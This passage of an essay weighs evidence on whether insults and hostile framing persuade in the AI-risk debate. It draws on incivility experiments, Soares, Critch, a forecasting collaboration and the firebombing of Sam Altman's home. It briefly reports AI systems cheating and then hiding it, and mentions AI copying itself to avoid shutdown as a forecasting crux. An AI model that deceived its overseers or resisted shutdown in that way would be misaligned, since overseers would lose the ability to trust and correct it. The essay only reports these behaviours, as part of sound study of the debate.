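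Insults might still persuade more people overall by attracting attention. Suppose a polite post persuades 10 of every 1,000 readers and a rude one persuades 9, but twice as many people see the rude one. If 1,000 people see the polite post, it persuades 10 people and the rude post persuades 18. People remember negative advertisements well, which gives this idea some support. But people who remember an attack may not want to hear more from the attacker. "Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say", by Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer, found that rudeness reduced people's interest in politicians' views. PsyPost covered the study in *Study suggests politicians' incivility on social media tends to backfire* (2023). People who share a post to complain about it also increase its audience without helping its author.

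### The optimist and his friends

In three further experiments, 356 people read invented political discussions on an online forum. Conservatives judged liberal arguments and liberals judged conservative ones. PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* quotes Popan, one of the researchers, as saying that name-calling and mockery make arguments seem less rational "even in circumstances where you are making good points". When an advocate mocks optimists, those who read her will likewise rate even a sound argument lower because of the mockery.

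These participants watched someone insult their side in general. An optimist insulted by name probably has more reason to resist, because he would have to accept the insult along with the conclusion, but the experiment didn't test this.

Labels were disputed earlier in the climate debate, where scholars argued for years over "denier", "sceptic" and "alarmist". *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, a review of that literature, concludes that these polarised labels reflect the quarrel and help to frame it as combative. Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse* reports that Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff, in a letter to a scientific journal, questioned the strategy of applying strong labels to people's views. They were answering a study that had sorted scientists by whether the evidence convinced them and had used words such as "denier". The review and the letter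 describe how labels affect a debate, but neither measures whether calling someone a denier changes that person's mind or the mind of someone who overhears it.

*Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* cites experiments in which calling a claim a conspiracy theory did not make people believe it less. The label still carries a stigma, since people tend to see conspiracists as gullible, crazy and dishonest. Online commenters avoided the term for their own beliefs and often argued when others applied it. If "denier" or "doomer" works the same way, it would damage the reputation of the person being labeled and start an argument about the word, without changing how much others believe the idea.

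*Labelling affects agreement with political statements of right-wing populist parties* reports that, among 221 people in Germany, agreement with a set of political statements fell from 3.20 to 2.97 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.40) when the researchers attributed the statements to the AfD, a right-wing populist party. People's answers also followed their existing opinion of the party more closely when it was named. The AfD's name is a fact about the source, not an insult, so this result resembles the one on financial interests. It suggests that writing "as Andreessen argues" would put off readers who dislike Andreessen without giving them a reason, and might please those who like him.

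### The speaker's own side

Frimer and Skitka found that even people who called themselves diehard supporters of Trump rated him higher when he answered a personal attack civilly. They had expected that supporters might reward an insult, since politicians often say they must throw "red meat" to their base. Civility never harmed a speaker in any of their studies.

Besides approval, a movement wants its members to give money, write to legislators and turn up. Lau and colleagues found a hint that negative campaigns bring committed partisans out to vote while keeping independents at home. Only nine studies addressed this and the result narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is what advocates of harsh language would predict. A movement that uses such language could get more work out of its members while losing the people it was trying to recruit.

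A movement with both rude and polite members might do better than one with only rude or only polite members. Research on the radical flank effect finds that a radical group can make observers more willing to support a moderate group in the same movement. According to PsyPost, Feinberg and Frimer raise the possibility that uncivil politicians make their civil colleagues look better, but leave it for future research. Frimer and Skitka found that uncivil remarks had little effect on the reputation of the speaker's party, which is evidence against both a large benefit and the fear that one rude member discredits everyone. A demand can also be radical without being rude. For example, a calm call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence makes compulsory testing look moderate.

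The proposal to shame AI developers as evil depends on their caring what their accusers think of them. A developer whose family, employer and government respect his work loses little when a small group of strangers condemns him. Undecided people will compare the charge with the programmers they know and may well decide that the accusers are the strange ones. Condemning more people makes persuasion harder, because anyone who invests in AI, works on it or defends it online would have to admit to being wicked in order to agree. A small group can still get a hearing for a narrow charge, such as that one company hid a test result, if it can produce a document that shows it.

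### Soares's case for courage

Policymakers are the audience safety advocates most want to reach, but there is less experimental evidence about them than about other audiences. The main evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from Nate Soares. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in June 2025, he argues that listeners pick up a speaker's attitude. In his view, if speakers seem ashamed of believing in the risk of extinction, listeners learn to see the belief as shameful, but they are more likely to take the risk seriously if speakers treat it as an obvious and serious threat.

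Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared, but they tried to sound moderate and said only that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, which he thought could begin within three years.

Soares's second piece of evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Most of the famous people he wrote to without an introduction never answered, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Nobody sent a milder version of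 the book to a similar group, so the praise can't show that bluntness worked better. It does show that a frank claim about extinction didn't stop some people in a cautious profession from praising the book.

The third case is Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to speak openly about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that its mildness was the problem. He points to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing companies. Soares argues that both men saw the dispute as one about an ordinary industry, and that it would look odd to ask for annual reports if everyone was about to die. He admits that he and his friend each read the same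 events as support for what they already thought, so the events don't show which of them is right.

Soares adds in a footnote that "cowardice" refers to what people say, not their tone, and that an impression of arrogance "can cause backlash". This separates conviction from contempt. "I think this technology will probably kill everyone, and governments should stop it" expresses complete conviction and belittles nobody. Yudkowsky's remark about the potted plant expressed contempt and gave no information about the danger. The experiments on incivility tested the effects of contempt. Optimists misuse them when they cite them against a calm statement that AI may kill everyone, and safety advocates misuse Soares when they cite him to defend a sneer.

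One of Soares's own suggestions is to ask a dismissive listener what makes him so confident when Nobel prizewinners, company heads and leading scientists are worried. That is a fair question for someone who has dismissed the subject without giving a reason. It would be a deflection if put to Pope, who had given his reasons at length, and he could answer by naming eminent researchers who aren't worried.

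Speakers also have to believe what they say with conviction. In the discussion of the essay, Soares said that the word "risks" describes remote possibilities, and that someone who sees a car heading for a cliff should shout at it to stop. Another participant, who puts the risk at about 25%, answered that he couldn't honestly tell people to stop everything, because many ways of stopping AI would leave the world worse off. He compared this to Iranians who were sure that the Shah's regime had to end but gave too little thought to what would replace it. He thinks speaking with courage means stating a conditional view plainly.

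### Anecdotes, tests and elections

Forum users tell their own stories about what persuades people. Some know readers who avoided Yudkowsky's book because of his manner. One wrote that commentators bring up Yudkowsky's statements with obvious irritation but rarely do so with Hinton's or Max Tegmark's, and conceded that this might only be because Yudkowsky is the loudest. Another described explaining the danger of AI to his father, who thought the worry was about giving powerful tools to bad people. His father understood when he added that a builder who puts a highway through an anthill doesn't hate the ants. His first attempt had been polite but unclear. Stories like these suggest what to test, but they can't show how common the reactions are, because people who give up on the book or finish it rarely post about it.

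A proper test would be easy to design. Researchers could give undecided people the same article about AI in four versions. One would only explain the danger. The others would add, respectively, a statement of the company's financial interest, the accusation that its managers are gambling with people's lives, and an insult to those managers. Participants would report their beliefs, their support for a particular law and their opinion of the writer, both before reading and some weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, such a test needs roughly

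*n* = 16 / *d*²

people for each version. For an effect of 0.2 that is 400 people a version, or 1,600 in all. For an effect of 0.1 it is 1,600 a version. The effects of tone that Schmid and Werner measured were mostly below 0.2, so a campaign that tries out two slogans on 100 people each will learn almost nothing about tone.

Campaigns can also misjudge a message by asking which of two messages people find convincing. One that blames companies may win simply because many people already dislike large companies. The message persuades only if people who read it end up with different views from similar people who didn't. If the findings of Barnes and colleagues apply here, stating who profits should lower trust in a company's reassurances. The findings give no reason to expect that calling its managers evil would lower that trust further.

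Elections are an even poorer test, because a candidate's party, record, opponent or district can decide a race. Political funds tied to the AI industry spend money on campaigns, and candidates can make that money an issue. Safety advocates will be tempted to explain such a candidate's win as voters punishing the industry for trying to buy a seat, and optimists to explain her loss as voters rejecting alarmism. Even when Lau and colleagues combined 16 findings on actual votes, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

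### Public concern in 2026

Growing public concern about AI in 2026 doesn't show that hostile language persuades, though some advocates will take it as proof, because too much else happened at the same time. Companies released much stronger models, and AI systems caused incidents that made the news. In September alone, Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger made a forecast and Dario Amodei called for slower progress. A person who became worried that month may have read an insult, a calm explanation, a news report and a resignation letter in the same week.

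Soares and another safety researcher had already disagreed about this in 2025. The researcher thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. He credited much of the shift to frank advocates, but also said that stories of AI cheating and then hiding it had contributed at least as much as new capabilities. These explanations are compatible. Frank warnings may have prepared people to understand the incidents, or the incidents may have made people willing to listen to warnings they had ignored.

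Yudkowsky was blunt for years before most people paid attention, so his bluntness alone can't explain why concern rose when it did. Comparing his readers with other people wouldn't show whether bluntness persuades, since people who choose to read a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried to begin with. A worried public also gives blunt speakers bigger audiences, so the influence can run the other way.

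Political commentators wrongly treated the American presidential election of 1988 as the standard proof that attack advertisements work. George H. W. Bush trailed by ten points, his campaign ran a set of notorious attack advertisements, and he won comfortably. Lau and colleagues cite later research that found Bush had closed the gap before the attacks began, and that his opponent, Michael Dukakis, attacked him just as early and as often.

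## What hostile language does to the debate

Insults may make it harder for the two sides to learn from each other, even if they change few readers' minds about AI. In a healthy debate, people answer objections or admit which ones they can't answer. They look for cruxes, which are beliefs that, if wrong, would change their conclusions. They sometimes change their minds in public, and critics keep participating. The exchange under Quintin Pope's post about Eliezer Yudkowsky did fairly well by these standards because each side conceded a point. Pope later left the site, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to how people treated him there.

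### From enmity to catastrophe

Critch (2026) argues in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* that hostile speech can increase the danger from AI. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, published the essay on LessWrong in March 2026. He describes how promoting enmity between two groups could lead to conflict and then to catastrophe. Conflict alone worries him less, because people in conflict may still be looking for a solution that suits both of them, while enemies generally aren't. Someone outside both groups can also promote enmity, sometimes just by telling two leaders that they hate each other.

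A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose two AI companies are considering an agreement to slow down. Each gains 4 points if the other keeps to the agreement, loses 6 if the other cheats, and gets nothing without an agreement. If a company thinks its rival will cheat with probability *q*, signing is worth

4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q*.

At *q* = 0.3, signing is worth 1 point, so the company signs. If a commentator persuades the company that the rival is an enemy and *q* rises to 0.5, signing is worth −1 point and the company refuses. The rival then has a reason to distrust the company.

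Critch uses an invented speaker, Alice, to illustrate different levels of promoting enmity. She does not promote it at all if someone asks her privately whether two leaders hate each other and she says she isn't sure. She promotes it minimally if she tells an outsider that they do, and weakly if she tells colleagues connected with the leaders' groups. She promotes it moderately if she announces in a meeting of both groups that each obviously wants to destroy the other, and strongly if she tells one of the leaders, in a prominent social media post, that the other "hates you and wants to destroy you". Alice could be right at every level, because the scale measures her audience and emphasis.

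As a real example, Critch cites a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts they would. He was struck that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether it helps to set military leaders against AI developers. He thinks perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI to some degree, but he saw much of this in private conversations with activists, so readers can't check it.

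One commenter objected that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group may lose by failing to notice that another already treats it as an enemy. The calculation supports him. If the actual probability that the rival company will cheat is 0.8, a company that signs loses 4 points on average, and a warning would prevent that loss. Critch agreed that warnings about real enemies can help, but he denied that Yudkowsky was giving one, because Yudkowsky had also written that Hegseth's position was even worse than that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The commenter reread the post and concluded that it warned political leaders in general about AI leaders as a group. Even on that reading, the phrase Critch quotes includes no evidence Hegseth could use to judge the warning.

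Another reader thought hostility could be useful even against people who mean well, because anger at their negligence rouses others faster than calm disagreement does. The first commenter replied that anger also makes it harder to show the negligent group its mistake, and that both groups would spend effort fighting each other.

The most serious objection to keeping quiet about hostility is that it can hide the truth. A commenter argued that the relationship between Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had very likely gone beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend AI summits and researchers write plans on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together. If they can't, people who keep quiet about the hostility leave policymakers and researchers relying on a false assumption.

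This is a good argument against a rule of silence, but it doesn't justify contempt. Planners would learn more from a list of Altman and Amodei's public quarrels than from a claim that they want to destroy each other. Hostility can also ease. About six months after this exchange, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow AI down.

Critch suggests gentle replies to people who promote enmity, such as saying that a remark "pushes for bad equilibria between people and groups". He denies that this is tone policing, because it threatens nobody. But such a reply doesn't by itself address whether the remark is true, which Hegseth would want to know. Someone who objects to the tone could also ask, "What have these executives done that makes you think so?"

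In the same discussion, a participant wrote that people who insist on building superintelligence "absolutely are enemies", and compared them to someone attempting murder. After others objected, he compared them instead to a scientist who experiments on people without their consent. One of his critics had warned that when a developer is called a murderer, someone who might have talked him into stopping may decide that he can't be persuaded and not try.

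Critch presents this path as a possibility and admits it is hard to judge how much any given statement promotes enmity. He has no data on how often hostile words between AI groups have led to conflict, or how often warnings have prevented harm.

### What the two sides disagree about

When safety advocates call optimists suicidal, greedy or unserious, they attribute the disagreement to the optimists' character. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for its source in the arguments of both sides. The study used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's opinions into a conclusion and its supporting premises, then sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They also added unstated premises that a speaker's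 argument needed.

The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and similar risks. The researchers compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except pairs from the same person. When a pair conflicted, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table gives each type's average share of the root disagreements and its share of all the premises in the same arguments.

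| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and both are more common there than in the arguments as a whole. Value judgements are less common. The small remainder concerns definitions.

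Calling the optimist Yann LeCun suicidal would misrepresent him, because he and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he points out that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while modifying itself.

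Koçak and colleagues don't claim to know why speakers hold their views, so their results don't rule out greed as a motive. Owning shares might make an executive's forecast too hopeful, but a critic still has to refute the forecast. Some of the disputes are not only about prediction. Nick Bostrom and Olle Häggström disagree partly about what people owe to future generations and whether the public must consent, and a better forecast wouldn't settle either question.

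Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the first stage of the method, but it doesn't show that the models sorted the disagreements correctly. The guests were mostly experts on a podcast that favours technical talk, and a guest who cared little about human survival would be unlikely to say so. The method can still detect disputes about values. On AI companions, value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements, because guests argued about whether a relationship with a machine counts as real. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes over forecasts may "harden into conflicts of identity and value", after which evidence would do less to resolve them, but they didn't test whether hostile language causes this.

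If the sides mostly disagree about predictions, patient discussion might bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, describes an attempt in which people who disagreed investigated the question together. The institute recruited 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read background material, made forecasts and talked online and by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

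During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement.

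The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Much of the rest came from deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the view that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, for example through extinction or a collapse in population, and the concerned group gave 40%.

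Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what the failure to converge means. One said that people predicting a break with history need longer arguments than people predicting more of the same. Another replied that a long argument that doesn't persuade skilled forecasters is probably a bad one. Both points are reasonable, and neither reader attributed the other group's view to its character.

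The collaboration shows that sustained and apparently good-natured discussion doesn't guarantee agreement. It can't show that hostility is harmless, because no second group debated the same questions while trading insults. It also had only 22 participants and was funded by Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. The collaboration also found that both groups would have learned a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. If people are influenced by colleagues they respect, an advocate who persuades one optimist may also reach several of his colleagues, and may lose that chance by insulting him.

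Opponents can also agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, expect far larger changes than Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do. Yet in November 2025 the four of them and two others wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AIs should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress happening in secret. They also agree that AI able to do virtually everything humans can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.

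The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of them tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to fail. Their long-term expectations still differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for AI matching people at nearly everything range from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safeguards outside the AI itself will help manage the risks, but the *AI 2027* authors expect such safeguards to fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

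An advocate who dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor as unserious would have lost two allies on audits and whistleblower protection. But people who agree in general terms can still disagree about the details of a law, and both men have objected to safety bills such as the one California's governor vetoed in 2024. The people who signed the statement had also chosen to work with their opponents, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen between Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen.

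### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a security gate, but guards put the fire out and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors accuse him of the attack and of threatening to burn down the headquarters. He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

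Most claims about the suspect's motives come from the prosecution's side of the criminal case. According to the FBI's complaint, he carried a document about the danger AI poses to humanity, which discussed killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that court filings quote him as warning of "impending extinction". El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called the attack planned and targeted, and the suspect's lawyer, who called it a property crime at best. She has since said that he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In June, police were still investigating whether he had help.

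Safety groups quickly condemned the attack. Duffy reports for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the campaign group PauseAI said the suspect had posted on its open online forum but was not a formal member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for". Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when people told him it would. Stop AI added that it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before. But some people on social media called the attack justified.

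Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected publicly. He called the violence unjustified and acknowledged that a few bad actors may have encouraged it, but said it was bad for the debate to lump all critics together as "doomers" and suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. Wolfe publicly withdrew part of his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, because Lehane had also said that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions about AI.

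Altman suggested that a critical profile of him, published in The New Yorker earlier that week, was another cause. The timing makes it doubtful that the profile was a main cause. SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that, according to records, the suspect had checked into a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, the Monday of that week. Stop AI says he had asked about violent talk earlier in the year. Altman also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

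Lehane's claim is harder to assess. If the filings are accurate, the suspect had absorbed the idea that AI may cause human extinction. But that idea also appears in courteous academic papers and in warnings from industry leaders, and those warnings can motivate opponents too. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Wynd Kaufmyn, who is on trial for a non-violent blockade, cited Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us" as one of her reasons. If alarming ideas are to blame for the attack, the industry shares the blame because it spread some of them.

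The attack on Altman's home can't show whether insults cause violence, because a calm warning and an abusive one may both convince a listener that AI will kill everyone. Many people have heard such warnings without attacking anyone, and illness may have mattered more than either kind of warning. Violence over AI also doesn't always come from fear of extinction. Three days before the attack, someone reportedly fired shots into an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note opposing data centres.

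Advocates can still be careful about how they describe their opponents. At a Stop AI press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger urged people to take non-violent action, but also said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Most listeners believe they may use force against someone who holds a gun to their head, so the image undercuts his call for non-violence. He could have avoided the problem by saying, "These companies are taking a risk with our lives, and only the law should stop them."

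Optimists have to be careful too. The attack proves nothing about the safety advocates who condemned it, just as one dishonest executive wouldn't prove that other optimists lie. But some will see the attack as proof of Andreessen's 2023 claim that the safety movement's position already included calls for physical violence.

Fournes fears that attacks will discredit a peaceful movement. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, thinks the movement is gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticise its radicals, because such attacks can make moderates seem more credible. Violence also affects who is willing to speak. OpenAI has long encouraged its employees to take off their badges before leaving the office, and an engineer who worries about being recognised is less likely to defend his work at a public meeting.

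### How to count the hostility on each side

Researchers have not established which side is more hostile. Koçak and colleagues counted reasons rather than insults, and the experiments on incivility mostly used politicians or invented exchanges. Lists of examples can't settle the question, because each camp can collect the other's worst remarks. A fair count would need a few thousand posts and careful attention to who wrote them.

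Researchers should match the speakers by reach. Suppose that in both camps, 20% of famous people's posts and 5% of everyone else's are hostile. If famous people wrote 60% of the optimists' posts in the sample and 20% of the advocates' posts, 14% of the optimists' posts would be hostile and 8% of the advocates', even though the two camps behave identically. Matching by occupation would also help, since campaigners and professors write differently. The researchers should choose posts at random from the same months, because a sample of widely shared posts would probably contain too many insults.

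Coders would then mark each post for labels, sneers, abuse, claims about motives and deflection. They would also note whether the writer answered an argument, either in the post or in a linked piece. They should not know which side wrote the post, so someone would first remove names and replace words such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" with neutral markers. Some posts would still reveal the writer's side, for example by predicting extinction. The researchers could ask the coders to guess each writer's side and report how often they were right. They could also recruit coders from both camps and check whether each is more lenient towards its own.

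Two coders can agree often simply because most posts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, both coders call 60 hostile and 870 harmless, and they split evenly on the other 70. They agree 93% of the time, but chance alone would give about 83%, so κ is only 0.59. The researchers would do well to sharpen their definitions and try again before comparing the camps.

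To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate of hostility from a 15% rate, researchers would need about 680 posts from each side if every post were independent. But posts by the same person tend to resemble each other. With ten posts per writer and a modest correlation of 0.2 between posts by the same writer, the number rises to about 1,900 posts from 190 people on each side. Language models could do the first round of coding, as they did for the podcast, but AI companies make those models and have a stake in the result, so people should check a large sample from both camps.

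Researchers could measure the effects of insults, which a count would not show, by comparing pairs of discussions that began in the same way but where only one turned hostile. They could record how many objections received an answer, whether anyone named a crux or changed position, and which critics were still posting six months later. Matched discussions may still differ in ways the researchers can't see, since people are ruder about subjects they were never going to agree on. A forum could get better evidence by reminding a randomly chosen half of its users, before they post, to answer the argument.
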